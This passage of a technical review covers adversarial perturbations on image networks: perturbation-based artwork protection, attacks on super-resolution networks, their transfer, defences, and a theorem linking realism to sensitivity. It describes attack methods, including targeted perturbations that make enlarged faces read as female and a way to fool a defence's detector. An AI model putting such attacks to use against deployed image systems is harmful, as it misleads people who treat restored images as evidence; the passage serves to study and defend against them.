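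Protection can also fail when nobody tries to remove the perturbation. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to convert artworks into a different style named in a prompt. With both Glaze and Mist, the result from the protected artwork matched the prompt at least as well as the result from the original in 54 to 57 per cent of cases. They conclude that protection may even help the person editing the image, but the figures support only the weaker claim that it did not reliably prevent this kind of editing. A close match to the prompt could also mean that less of the artwork survived, which an artist might welcome. Glaze aims to prevent imitation of the painter's own style, which is a different task from turning a Baroque painting into a Cubist one.

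### How long protection lasts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues reviewed this field in August 2026 in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*. They list 15 methods against unauthorised training of image generators and describe all of them as black-box, since an artist can't inspect the model that someone will use. They class 11 of the 15, including Glaze, as non-adaptive. They find that two more resist ordinary processing such as compression, and that only StyleGuard and one other resist deliberate cleaning. Only two of the 15, including Glaze, had undergone what they call external evaluation, meaning tests on systems outside the researchers' control or with human users.

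Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that protecting an artwork with a perturbation is difficult because the artist has to choose the perturbation before publishing the image and can't revise the copies already in circulation. Anyone who wants to use the image can wait for a better cleaning method or a different encoder and try as often as they like. They therefore advise against promising complete prevention, and suggest measuring how much extra effort or computation the protection requires from someone trying to use the image.

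Even so, Zhang, Chen and colleagues expect the approach to endure. They argue that networks trained by gradient descent rely on faint patterns that people ignore, and that a decade of new architectures has not changed this. But an artist also needs the perturbation in an already published painting to keep working, and future encoders may resist it even if they are all vulnerable to some other perturbation. With CAST, for example, some further training of the same VGG-19 was enough to remove most of the effect. For new work, the artist can compute a new perturbation if the new encoder or something similar is available.

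For engineers, the vulnerability is a defect. Two paintings that look the same should give the same style, and a system that fails this test may also fail on harmless noise, as CAST did. The same defect lets artists protect their work, and repairing it would remove that protection. The adversarially trained loss networks that improved style transfer for Nakano could have this side effect, as could later work on robust encoders for image generators. Protection might still be possible against a robust encoder, but it would probably require larger and more visible changes to the artwork. Neither Li, Ren and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested a style-transfer system with an adversarially trained encoder, so the size of this effect is unknown.

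## Attacks on super-resolution networks

A trained super-resolution network runs without VGG, so an attacker has to perturb the low-resolution input image and exploit the super-resolution network's weights. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested eight deep networks this way and found all of them highly vulnerable. Six of the eight were trained only to reduce pixel error, so a network can be vulnerable without any perceptual loss. It is harder to establish whether a perceptual loss makes a network more vulnerable.

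### The basic attack

Choi and colleagues adapted the iterated attack of Kurakin and colleagues. Let $f$ be the network, $X_0$ the small image and $X$ its perturbed copy. In place of a classifier's cost, the attack increases the change in the output:

$$L(X)=\|f(X)-f(X_0)\|_2$$

The step size is $\varepsilon/T$ for a budget of $\varepsilon$ and $T$ steps. The attacker doesn't need the true high-resolution photograph, because the reference is the network's output for the clean image. As printed, the procedure starts at $X_0$, where $L$ has no usable gradient, so an implementation needs a slightly altered starting point.

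Choi and colleagues ran their attack for 50 steps at six perturbation limits from 1/255 to 32/255. At 8/255, each step moves a pixel value by 0.16 grey levels. A value therefore reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all 50 steps, and the average change is well below the limit.

All the networks enlarge images by a factor of four. EDSR is the largest, with 43.1 million parameters, and EDSR-baseline is a version of it with 1.5 million. RCAN has 815 convolutional layers. CARN and CARN-M are light networks, and CARN-M is intended for mobile devices. ESRGAN and 4PP-EUSR use a GAN loss for more natural texture, and RRDB is ESRGAN's architecture without the GAN. For comparison, Choi and colleagues also attacked bicubic interpolation, an old method that computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. They used three standard collections of photographs, Set5,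 Set14 and BSD100, which contain 5, 14 and 100 images.

The evaluation used PSNR to compare the clean input with the attacked input, and the two resulting outputs with each other. Neither comparison uses the ground-truth image, so the output PSNR measures stability rather than quality. Bicubic interpolation was the most stable method by this measure, although it enlarges clean images less well than the networks do.

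For EDSR on Set5 with a budget of 8/255, the PSNR was 41.37 decibels at the input and 17.05 at the output. The root-mean-square change in grey levels is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=255\times10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$$

which gives about 2 levels at the input and 36 at the output. EDSR therefore amplified the perturbation about 16 times. The larger number of pixels in the output doesn't explain this, because both figures are averages per pixel value. In the printed examples, the attacked inputs look unchanged, while most of the outputs have a pattern like a fingerprint all over them. ESRGAN's output is the worst, with damage in every part of the picture.

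Larger networks tended to be more vulnerable. On BSD100 at 8/255, the attack left a PSNR of 16.14 decibels for EDSR, 19.19 for EDSR-baseline and 26.66 for CARN-M, which has only 0.3 million parameters. These networks also differ in other ways, so size may not be the cause.

Choi and colleagues also estimated vulnerability without running the attack. If each pixel value may change by at most $\varepsilon$, then to first order $L$ can rise by at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|_1$, where $\|\nabla L\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradients. They computed this sum at 1,024 random points within 1/255 of each image and kept the largest value, which is a rough local estimate of a Lipschitz constant. The estimate agreed closely with the attack results, both between networks and between images enlarged by the same network, and was highest for ESRGAN. Part of this agreement is expected because the attack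 follows the same gradient.

### Universal, partial and targeted attacks

The basic attack computes a new perturbation for each image. In the universal attack, Choi and colleagues looked for a single perturbation $\Delta$ that does the most damage on average over all images of a dataset, which they cropped to the same size:

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|f(X_0^k+\Delta)-f(X_0^k)\big\|_2$$

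The universal attack was slightly weaker than the basic attack and changed the inputs somewhat more. For RCAN, a universal perturbation of 4/255 computed on BSD100 also degraded the outputs for images from Set14, which were not used to compute it. An attacker could therefore prepare the perturbation in advance and add it to new images.

In the partial attack, Choi and colleagues perturbed only the central quarter of the image and measured the damage outside it. The perturbation spreads a little further with every layer because each convolution mixes neighbouring pixels. The PSNR of ESRGAN's output in the untouched region fell below 30 decibels for every budget and dataset except the smallest budget on Set5. Choi and colleagues treat two images with a PSNR above 30 decibels as visually identical. This is only a rule of thumb, since 30 decibels corresponds to an average change of 8 grey levels,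 and a regular pattern of that strength can be visible on a smooth surface.

They also reversed the sign of the step to pull the output towards a chosen picture. With a budget of 16/255, 4PP-EUSR enlarged a video frame of a man with open eyes so that 10 of 20 viewers saw the eyes as closed. ESRGAN enlarged a photograph of a scorecard so that all 20 viewers read the number 87 as 89. These are two selected examples, but they show that an attack can change what a picture appears to show as well as make it ugly.

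### Transfer between networks

Choi and colleagues computed perturbations on one network and applied them to another. The next table gives the PSNR between clean and attacked outputs on BSD100 at 8/255. Lower values mean more damage.

| Perturbation from | EDSR | RCAN | ESRGAN | RRDB | CARN | CARN-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 16.14 | 25.82 | 16.26 | 23.57 | 32.80 | 37.74 |
| EDSR-baseline | 24.44 | 23.65 | 15.15 | 22.29 | 26.82 | 33.62 |
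| RCAN | 30.57 | 15.89 | 18.94 | 29.74 | 35.57 | 40.46 |
| ESRGAN | 28.64 | 28.59 | 9.57 | 24.46 | 33.30 | 36.56 |
| RRDB | 25.55 | 25.31 | 15.86 | 14.59 | 32.91 | 38.11 |
| CARN | 24.12 | 23.83 | 15.24 | 22.15 | 19.40 | 33.51 |

Perturbations made for CARN and EDSR-baseline transferred best, and those made for RCAN transferred worst. Choi and colleagues suggest that RCAN recovers texture differently from the other networks, so that perturbations made for it exploit behavior the others don't share.

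ESRGAN is so fragile that a perturbation made for any of the other networks damaged it about as much as a white-box attack damaged EDSR or RCAN. Sharing an architecture made little difference. Perturbations from RRDB, which has the same architecture as ESRGAN, left ESRGAN at 15.86 decibels, while those from CARN, a much smaller and quite different network, left it at 15.24. ESRGAN's perturbations also damaged RRDB less than CARN's did.

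### Feature loss or GAN loss

The white-box attack left ESRGAN with a PSNR of 9.57 decibels and RRDB with 14.59, or average changes of about 85 and 48 grey levels. Both networks have the same architecture and 16.7 million parameters, so the difference must come from training. Choi and colleagues attribute it to the GAN loss, which rewards sharp texture and so could train a network to turn small irregularities in its input into texture.

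But ESRGAN's training differs from RRDB's in two ways. Castillo, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Real-World Super-Resolution through Adversarial Robustness*, who build on ESRGAN, write its objective as

$$L_G=L_1+L_{percep}+L_G^{GAN}$$

where $L_1$ is a pixel error and $L_{percep}$ the perceptual loss. Training on $L_1$ alone removes both the perceptual loss and the GAN loss, so the comparison can't assign the blame to either.

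*Deep Image Destruction* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) attacked 16 networks for five tasks, including SRResNet and SRGAN. These two also share an architecture, and SRGAN's attacked outputs looked worse than SRResNet's. But SRGAN, introduced in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), combines a loss on VGG features with a GAN loss, so this comparison also can't isolate the effect of the VGG loss.

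Limited evidence suggests that a GAN loss can be enough to make a network vulnerable without a VGG loss. The deblurring network DeepDeblur and the CycleGAN networks, which convert horses into zebras or photographs into van Goghs, use a GAN loss but no VGG loss in their original form, and they were among the more vulnerable networks in *Deep Image Destruction*. However, they also perform different tasks from the others, and the CycleGAN that converts apples into oranges was much less vulnerable than the one for horses, despite having the same architecture and losses. Choi and colleagues think this is because the apple network mostly recolours red areas and needs little analysis of texture.

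Sensitivity may also depend more on how sharp the output is than on which loss produced it. A network trained on pixel error outputs something close to the average of all plausible textures, which shifts only slightly when the input does. A network that has to output a sharp image must produce one of these textures, and a small change to the input can change which one it produces. Either loss could then increase sensitivity to the extent that it sharpens the image, and *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) proves a general link of this kind.

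No published experiment seems to separate the effects of VGG and GAN losses on adversarial robustness. Such an experiment would train four networks with the same architecture and data, using pixel error alone, pixel error with a VGG loss, pixel error with a GAN loss, and all three. It would then run a white-box attack on each network's input. *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* trained networks much like these but compared only their image quality.

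If networks trained with a VGG loss inherit VGG's weaknesses, perturbations computed on VGG should damage them more than versions trained without that loss. *Deep Image Destruction* applied universal perturbations from VGG-16 and two other classifiers to its networks. Transfer between classifiers and image-to-image networks was usually weaker than transfer within either group, which gives no sign of inheritance. However, Choi and colleagues don't discuss the relevant comparison, between SRGAN and SRResNet.

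### Reference images and newer architectures

The broadest comparison of training losses concerns reference-based super-resolution, in which the network also receives a sharp photograph of a similar scene and uses its texture. In *RefSR-Adv*, Dai and Jiang (2026) perturbed only this reference, not the low-resolution input, with a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps from a random start. They attacked two versions of each of four architectures, one trained on pixel error alone and one with VGG and GAN losses added. TTSR and DATSR are Transformers, which can use information from distant parts of an image, and MASA is a convolutional network. SSMTF uses Mamba, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence and updates a running summary at each step.

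Here PSNR and SSIM compare the output with the true image. The table shows how far each fell under attack, averaged over the three datasets.

| Network | PSNR drop, pixel loss only | PSNR drop, all losses | SSIM drop, pixel loss only | SSIM drop, all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | 3.9 dB | 4.5 dB | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| MASA | 2.5 dB | 5.3 dB | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| DATSR | 10.1 dB | 11.1 dB | 0.23 | 0.31 |
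| SSMTF | 9.1 dB | 8.8 dB | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Dai and Jiang treat SSMTF as an exception because its PSNR fell slightly further without the perceptual and GAN losses. They suggest that Mamba's running summary accumulates the perturbation and that the additional losses dampen this accumulation. A simpler explanation is that the pixel-trained version started from a higher PSNR. Its attacked output was still closer to the true image on all three datasets, and its SSIM fell less. By SSIM, the version with all the losses did worse for every architecture on every dataset. This confirms the pattern seen with ESRGAN and SRGAN on four more architectures, but the perceptual and GAN losses were again added together, so the results don't separate their effects.

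The architecture made a larger difference than the loss functions. TTSR and MASA shrink the reference image before matching it to the input, which removes much of the fine pattern in the perturbation. DATSR and SSMTF match it at full resolution to recover more detail, and their PSNR fell by about twice as much or more. The attack also worked better when the reference resembled the input more closely, because the network then copies more from it. Gaussian noise within the same perturbation limit lowered PSNR by at most 0.2 decibels.

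*On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* (2023) noted that almost all earlier robustness tests of restoration networks had left out Transformers. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) reports on a different threat, in which a network's supplier trains it to mislead a classifier that is later applied to the upscaled image. SwinIR, a Transformer, was the easiest network to compromise this way and lost little image quality. That result concerns hidden behaviour added in training, so it doesn't show how SwinIR would respond to a perturbed input.

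Many recent super-resolution systems use diffusion models, but there appears to be no comparable attack study of them. Dai and Jiang left them out because they generate an image through random denoising steps. The same input can give different outputs even without an attack, so a study would have to compare the change in the output with this ordinary variation. An attacker would also have to average the gradient over many random runs, each with many steps. Systems built on Stable Diffusion may be easier to attack through its encoder, which the perturbations that protect artworks already exploit.

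### Other tasks and frequencies

*Deep Image Destruction* compares networks for colouring, deblurring, denoising, super-resolution and image translation using a vulnerability index, the input PSNR divided by the output PSNR. The index is close to 1 for random noise and higher for a successful attack. For the EDSR example above, it would be 41.37/17.05, or 2.4. The index is easy to read but slightly misleading, because decibels are logarithmic and the amplification depends on the difference between the two PSNRs. An input PSNR of 36 and an output PSNR of 11.68 would give the same amplification, about 16 times, but an index of 3.1.

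The three denoising networks resisted the attacks best. They have learned to remove small irregularities that don't belong to the picture, such as adversarial perturbations. Super-resolution and colourisation networks have to add information missing from the input, so they amplify faint details, including the perturbation.

Choi and colleagues also restricted the perturbation to low spatial frequencies (broad, gradual changes) or high ones (fine patterns). Super-resolution networks were more vulnerable to high frequencies. A low-frequency perturbation could also spoil EDSR's output, but only when it was strong enough to be visible in the input. Deblurring was more vulnerable to low frequencies, because a blurred photograph has little fine detail and the network relies on the broad changes that remain. Perturbations made for other tasks also damaged SRGAN easily. Those made for image-translation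 networks affected it as much as those made for other super-resolution networks. This matches ESRGAN's poor resistance to perturbations made for every other network.

### Networks for any enlargement factor

Newer networks can enlarge an image by any factor, including fractional ones. An encoder turns the small image into features. A second network, LIIF in the original version, uses these features and a pair of coordinates to predict the colour at that point. Enlarging an image 30 times in each direction requires 900 queries for each original pixel. The basic attack needs the whole output at every step, so its use of time and memory grows with the number of queries.

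Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*, sample points from the enlarged picture so that the amount of computation does not depend on the enlargement factor. They divide the picture into as many blocks as the small image has pixels, pick four random points in each, and maximise the change in colour at these points. Because the picture is continuous, changing the colour at one point also changes it nearby. A second term in the objective increases the difference between each point and a very close neighbour, which adds fine detail that the networks handle poorly.

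On BSD100 at ×4, this attack reduced output PSNR to 16.62 dB for LIIF, 17.14 dB for LTE and 12.35 dB for CiaoSR. The same perturbed image also degraded the output at ×30, where PSNR was 17.75, 20.42 and 12.89 dB respectively. CiaoSR's lower scores don't establish that it is the most fragile, because its inputs had changed more, with a PSNR of 32.80 dB against about 38.4 dB for the other two. The differences between input and output PSNR imply that LIIF and LTE amplified the root-mean-square error about 12 times, and CiaoSR 10 to 11 times. The inputs may have changed by different amounts because the models scale pixel values differently. LIIF's values run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of only 4 grey levels.

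The damage hardly depends on how much the network enlarges the image. At a factor of 1.01, which adds a pixel or so on each side, LIIF's output PSNR had already fallen to 27.10 decibels, and at 1.5 it was 19.15. The network reconstructs every pixel from its features even when it adds almost none, and the perturbation grows during this reconstruction.

The basic attack of 2019 was slightly stronger where there was enough memory to run it. It reduced LIIF at ×4 to 16.37 decibels, compared with 16.62 for the other attack. Perturbations made for LIIF left the four other networks between 23.2 and 26.7 decibels at the same factor. The term for neighbouring points accounted for only about half a decibel of this damage.

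Huang and colleagues also tested human perception, which PSNR doesn't measure, by asking 60 people to compare images. Shown a clean and an attacked small image, participants couldn't decide which was better in 44 per cent of cases, preferred the attacked one in 29 per cent and preferred the clean one in 27 per cent. When they compared the enlarged versions, they preferred the one made from the clean image in 84 per cent of cases.

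### Defences and their cost on clean images

A defence that alters the input to a super-resolution network also lowers the quality of its output on unattacked images, because the network reproduces any blur the defence adds. A classifier can tolerate slight blurring because its predicted label stays the same.

Choi and colleagues tried two simple defences on EDSR in 2019. Shrinking the attacked image by one pixel and enlarging it back raised the PSNR between clean and attacked outputs from 16.14 to 25.01 decibels. Averaging the outputs for flipped and rotated copies of the image raised it to 23.47. Both defences disturb the exact alignment of the perturbation with the pixels, much as E-LPIPS does. The defences were apparently tested only against perturbations computed for the undefended network, and an attacker who knows of a defence can include it when computing the gradient.

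*Deep Image Destruction* compared more defences and measured their effect on clean images. JPEG compression reduced the effect of the attack most but also harmed clean images most. Averaging over flipped and rotated copies preserved clean quality best, followed by adversarial training. Damage from the attack remained clearly visible with every defence.

Yue, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks*, try to avoid the cost by acting only when they detect an attack. Their method has three parts:

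1. A mask converts the image, or the features inside the network, into spatial frequencies. It keeps the low ones and deletes many of the high ones at random, where perturbations tend to be strongest. The text describes deletion as more likely at higher frequencies, though the printed formula has the probabilities the other way round.
2. A small classifier examines the frequencies of the input and switches the masks off if the image seems clean.
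3. The network undergoes adversarial training, with two-step attacks at a budget of 6/255.

They added these parts to CDC, a network for enlarging real camera photographs, and tested the modified network on 100 images with a 10-step attack. PSNR here compares the output with the true photograph, so even the output for an unattacked image reaches only about 29 decibels.

| CDC with | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
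|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.33 | 23.05 | 18.98 |
| Adversarial training | 29.27 | 23.78 | 22.13 |
| Random mask | 28.56 | 25.81 | 23.97 |
| Random mask and adversarial training | 28.45 | 27.67 | 26.73 |
| Mask, adversarial training and detector | 29.30 | 27.65 | 26.88 |

The full method loses 0.03 decibels on clean images and recovers 7.9 decibels at the largest perturbation budget. Without the detector, it would lose 0.88 decibels on clean images. Adversarial training alone loses almost nothing on clean images but helps much less against attacks. It might do better with a stronger attack during training, as Mądry and colleagues found for classifiers.

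Huang and colleagues trained LIIF further on 8,000 clean images and 100 attacked ones, and report that its PSNR on clean images at ×4 rose slightly, from 27.596 to 27.603 decibels. Further training on clean images alone gave 27.602, so the attacked images contributed practically nothing to quality. They did lower the gradient-based estimate of vulnerability from 0.165 to 0.123. However, Huang and colleagues don't report how the retrained network performs under an actual attack, and a flatter gradient near clean images doesn't guarantee resistance further from them.

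Castillo and colleagues use adversarial training to make ESRGAN handle noise and camera faults absent from its training data. They start with a network trained on clean images, repeatedly perturb the small input image to increase the sum of the pixel and perceptual losses, and train the network to produce the correct enlargement from the perturbed image. Each attack starts from random noise that forms small clumps, as noise in real photographs often does. They report that this single network outperforms others built for particular kinds of degradation. Their main tests use degraded photographs and rely on LPIPS, so they provide little evidence about any loss of quality on clean images or about resistance to a deliberate attack. Part of each perturbation may also exploit VGG's weaknesses, raising the perceptual loss without visibly harming the picture, which would waste some of the training.

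The method of Yue and colleagues has the best published balance between protection and drawbacks, but its detector is a likely weak point. They did not attack the detector during adversarial training. An attacker could add a term to the objective that makes the detector classify the image as clean, which would keep the masks off. An attacker could also avoid the masks by perturbing lower frequencies, although the EDSR results in *Deep Image Destruction* suggest that such a perturbation would be easier to see.

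## A theorem linking perceptual quality to sensitivity in image restoration

ESRGAN's sharp outputs changed far more under attack than RRDB's blurrier ones, but that comparison doesn't show whether the sharpness or the losses that produced it made the difference. In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Guy Ohayon, Tomer Michaeli and Michael Elad proved that a method which gives one fixed output per input becomes arbitrarily sensitive to small input changes as its outputs approach perfect realism and perfect agreement with the input. The proof makes no assumption about the network's architecture or training losses.

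### Realism, consistency and the joint perceptual index

The theory treats a natural image $X$ and its degraded version $Y$, which may be smaller, blurred or noisy, as random vectors. An estimator is any method that turns $Y$ into a restored image $\hat X$. A deterministic estimator returns the same output for the same input, so $\hat X=f(Y)$ for some function $f$. A stochastic estimator also uses random numbers and can return different images for the same $Y$.

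A degradation is invertible if almost every degraded image $y$ has only one possible original. Formally, the posterior distribution $p_{X|Y}(\cdot|y)$, which gives the probability of each original given $y$, assigns probability 1 to a single image. Shrinking an image is not invertible. If each new pixel is the average of a 4 × 4 block of old pixels, a value of 100 can come from a flat grey block or from a checkerboard of 50 and 150.

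A restored image is consistent with its input if degrading it reproduces the input. When the degradation is noisy, one original can lead to many inputs, so the condition becomes statistical: $p_{Y|\hat X}=p_{Y|X}$. Perfect perceptual quality means that restored images have the same distribution as natural ones, $p_{\hat X}=p_X$. Each output then looks natural, and together the outputs are as varied as real photographs. A program that ignores its input and returns a random photograph would achieve this, so perfect perceptual quality isn't enough on its own.

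Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad combine the two requirements in the joint perceptual index $\varepsilon$, the Wasserstein distance between the distributions $p_{X,Y}$ and $p_{\hat X,Y}$:

$$\varepsilon=\inf\big(\mathbb{E}[d^{\,p}]\big)^{1/p}\qquad\text{with}\quad d=\|(X_1,Y_1)-(X_2,Y_2)\|$$

Here $(X_1,Y_1)$ is a natural image and its degraded version, and $(X_2,Y_2)$ is a restored image and its input. The infimum is over all ways of matching pairs of one kind with pairs of the other, so for $p=1$ the index is the smallest possible average distance between matched pairs. It is zero only when both realism and consistency are perfect.

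No deterministic estimator can reach zero, as Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022), in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, showed with Bayes' rule. If $\hat X$ is perfectly realistic and consistent, then

$$p_{\hat X|Y}=\frac{p_{Y|\hat X}\,p_{\hat X}}{p_Y}=\frac{p_{Y|X}\,p_X}{p_Y}=p_{X|Y}$$

so the estimator must draw its answers at random from the posterior. Where several originals fit the same input, it has to return each of them with the right frequency, and a deterministic estimator returns only one.

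### The theorem and its proof

The later paper covers deterministic estimators that come close to zero. Their sensitivity is measured by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which $\|f(y_1)-f(y_2)\|\le K\|y_1-y_2\|$ holds for all possible inputs. For a non-invertible degradation and any $\gamma>0$, there are positive constants $m_1$ and $m_2$ such that

$$K\ge\frac{m_1}{\sqrt\varepsilon}-m_2$$

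for every deterministic estimator whose index $\varepsilon$ is at most $\gamma$. The constants depend on the images, the degradation and $\gamma$, but not on $f$. Dividing the index by four doubles the first term, and the bound grows without limit as the index approaches zero.

A small example from the 2022 paper shows why. Suppose points are scattered evenly over a square of side 1, and an estimator must predict a point's height from its horizontal position. Always predicting 1/2 is the safest choice, but the outputs then form a flat line across the middle. To fill the square, the estimator can follow a zigzag that runs from bottom to top and back 50 times. Every point of the square is then within 0.01 of the zigzag, so a sample of outputs looks evenly scattered. But changing the input by 0.01 can now move the output from the bottom of the square to the top.

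The proof applies this idea to any non-invertible degradation. With ordinary Euclidean distances, it runs as follows:

1. Because the degradation is not invertible, a positive share of inputs have two groups of possible originals that lie at least some distance $\beta$ apart. Each group has at least some fixed probability.
2. A small index means that one can match natural pairs with restored pairs so that the typical distance is about $\varepsilon$. Markov's inequality limits how many matches can be much worse than this. The share with a distance of $t\sqrt\varepsilon$ or more is at most $(\sqrt\varepsilon/t)^p$.
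3. If $t$ is large enough, there must be an input $y$ for which an original from each group has a match closer than $t\sqrt\varepsilon$. These two matches are restored images, each with an input of its own.
4. Both of those inputs are close to $y$, so they are at most $2t\sqrt\varepsilon$ apart. The restored images are close to two very different originals, so they are at least $\beta-2t\sqrt\varepsilon$ apart.
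5. Dividing the second distance by the first gives a Lipschitz constant of at least $\beta/(2t\sqrt\varepsilon)-1$.

For example, with $\beta=10$, $t=1$ and an index of 0.01, two inputs at most 0.2 apart have outputs at least 9.8 apart, a ratio of at least 49. With an index of 0.0001, the ratio is at least 499. The square root comes from step 2, which allows matches to be less close so that enough of them qualify. It can make the bound loose, as with the zigzag in the square, which gets steeper in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, faster than the theorem requires.

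### A Gaussian example

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad also work through a case where the image is a single number. Let $X$ and the noise $N$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Y=X+N$. Then $Y$ has variance 2 and covariance 1 with $X$. An estimator with an index of zero must therefore have an output with variance 1 and covariance 1 with $Y$. The table compares three estimators.

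| Estimator | Output variance | Covariance with $Y$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y/2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $Y/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| $Y/2+W$, with $W$ random | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The least-squares estimate $Y/2$ has the smallest error, but its outputs have only half the variance of the true values, which appears as blur in an image. Multiplying $Y$ by $1/\sqrt2$ instead restores the variance to 1 but raises the covariance with $Y$ to $\sqrt2$. No multiple of $Y$ makes both equal to 1, because $aY$ has variance $2a^2$ and covariance $2a$ with $Y$. The third estimator draws from the posterior by adding a new random number $W$ with variance 1/2 to $Y/2$ each time. Its variance and its covariance with $Y$ are both 1, but its error is twice the least possible.

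A deterministic function can only approximate the third estimator. For inputs near a given $y$, its outputs have to scatter around $y/2$ with a variance of about 1/2, so it has to swing up and down over very short distances. To see whether a network would learn to do this, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad trained a small one with a GAN loss whose discriminator (the network that tells real from generated examples) received each output together with its input. They also penalized changes in the output caused by small random changes to the input. Without this penalty, the network learned a zigzag function. Stronger penalties made the curve smoother and raised the joint perceptual index.

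The estimator $Y/\sqrt2$ is perfectly realistic and also robust, since it passes on only 71 per cent of any change in its input. So in this example realism alone doesn't make an estimator sensitive, and the trouble begins only when consistency is required too. The same holds for the compromises between realism and squared error. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the known formula for the smallest error at a given distance $P$ from perfect realism:

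$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,0\}\big)^2$$

$D^*$ is the least-squares error and $P^*$ is the distance of the least-squares estimate from realism. Here they are 0.5 and $1-1/\sqrt2\approx0.29$, so perfect realism requires an error of 0.59, as in the table. The best compromises between error and realism are weighted averages of $Y/2$ and $Y/\sqrt2$, all of which change gradually with $Y$.

But $Y/\sqrt2$ removes noise poorly. The part it subtracts, $Y-Y/\sqrt2$, has a variance of 0.17, compared with 1 for the true noise, and is proportional to the output, although the true noise is independent of $X$. For inputs beyond about ±3.4, its error is larger than that of the random estimator. Super-resolution may not have such a simple solution anyway. At ×4, a network has to produce 16 values for every input value, and the outputs of a gently varying function can fill only a low-dimensional surface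 in the space of large images.

### The test on super-resolution networks

To test the prediction on real systems, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad compared 14 published networks for ×4 super-resolution. The networks included ESRGAN, RRDB, Real-ESRGAN, BSRGAN and two versions of SwinIR, one trained with a GAN loss and one for high PSNR. The inputs were 100 photographs from the DIV2K collection, degraded in three ways: bicubic shrinking and two more realistic degradations from super-resolution competitions.

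Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of such a network, so the researchers estimated sensitivity with the basic attack of Choi and colleagues at a budget of 1/255. They divided the size of the output change by the size of the input change and averaged this ratio over all images. The average can't exceed the Lipschitz constant. It is also more informative in practice, because the theorem guarantees only that one sensitive pair of inputs exists, while a high average means the network is sensitive around many ordinary photographs.

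They adapted FID for the joint perceptual index. They cut the images into 46,500 matching patches, passed each input patch and each large patch through Inception-v3, and joined the two sets of features into one vector per pair. They then computed the FID between the vectors for natural pairs and those for restored pairs.

Under all three degradations, the networks with a lower index were more sensitive, and none combined a low index with low sensitivity. The main plots leave out networks far from the trade-off curve, which makes the relation look tidier than it is, though the appendix includes them. These exceptions don't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum for sensitivity, so a network can be both unrealistic and fragile. The relation also held with other measures of statistical distance. One of these, a joint version of the Kernel Inception Distance, turned out to reflect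 only realism, not consistency.

The experiment fits the theorem but can't isolate its mechanism. All the networks with a low index used a GAN loss, and the networks also differed in architecture and training data. Like FID, the index depends on a classifier's features.

### Changing a later decision

If many sharp images are consistent with a small one, an attack may simply move the network's output from one valid image to another. This does harm when someone treats the invented detail as evidence. To demonstrate this, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad reduced 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 × 32 pixels, added noise, and enlarged them by a factor of 16 with GFPGAN, a face-restoration network trained with a GAN loss. They then perturbed the small images so that a classifier would label the enlarged faces as female. The perturbations had a budget of 16/255 and were barely visible.

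A second classifier, which played no part in the attack, labelled 63.3 per cent of the faces as female before the attack and 72.2 per cent after it. The attack switched 93 faces from male to female and 4 the other way. Many of the new faces had make-up or jewellery. As a control, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad trained RRDB on the same faces with pixel error alone. The share of its faces labelled female fell slightly, from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent, although the attack was meant to raise it.

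A similar attack on apparent age gave a less clear-cut result. The average age predicted for GFPGAN's faces rose from 32.3 to 38.8 years, while the average for faces from RRDB, the blurrier network, rose less, from 30.0 to 33.9.

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad used the same sensitivity to produce several plausible faces from one small image, differing in details such as hair. They searched for slightly perturbed inputs whose outputs differed as much as possible. A user could compare these faces to see which details the input does not determine. They presented only sample pictures, so it is unclear how well such a set represents the true range of possibilities.

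### The reach of the theorem

The theorem doesn't involve a loss network, so a perceptual loss is relevant only to the extent that training with it brings restored images closer to the distribution of natural images. A VGG loss that leaves a visible cross-hatch pattern may do little to bring them closer, and a GAN loss may do more. The theorem therefore supports the view that ESRGAN is more fragile because its images are more realistic, but it doesn't show how much each loss contributed.

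The constants $m_1$ and $m_2$ are also unknown for real photographs, because they depend on how far apart the possible originals are and how often such ambiguity occurs, and nobody has measured either. If $m_1$ is small, the bound may be negative for every existing network, in which case it rules nothing out. The experiments show the trade-off in current networks but don't establish that these networks are near the theoretical limit.

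The theorem's definition of realism is also stricter than many users need. A program could return one natural-looking enlargement for each small image and never produce most of the other possible ones, so its outputs would lack variety only as a collection. In super-resolution experiments, Ohayon and colleagues (2022) found that making deterministic networks more robust hardly changed precision (roughly the share of outputs that resemble real images) but lowered recall (the share of real images that the outputs cover). A robust network might therefore still produce individual pictures that look natural, although precision did fall in their experiments on filling in missing parts of faces.

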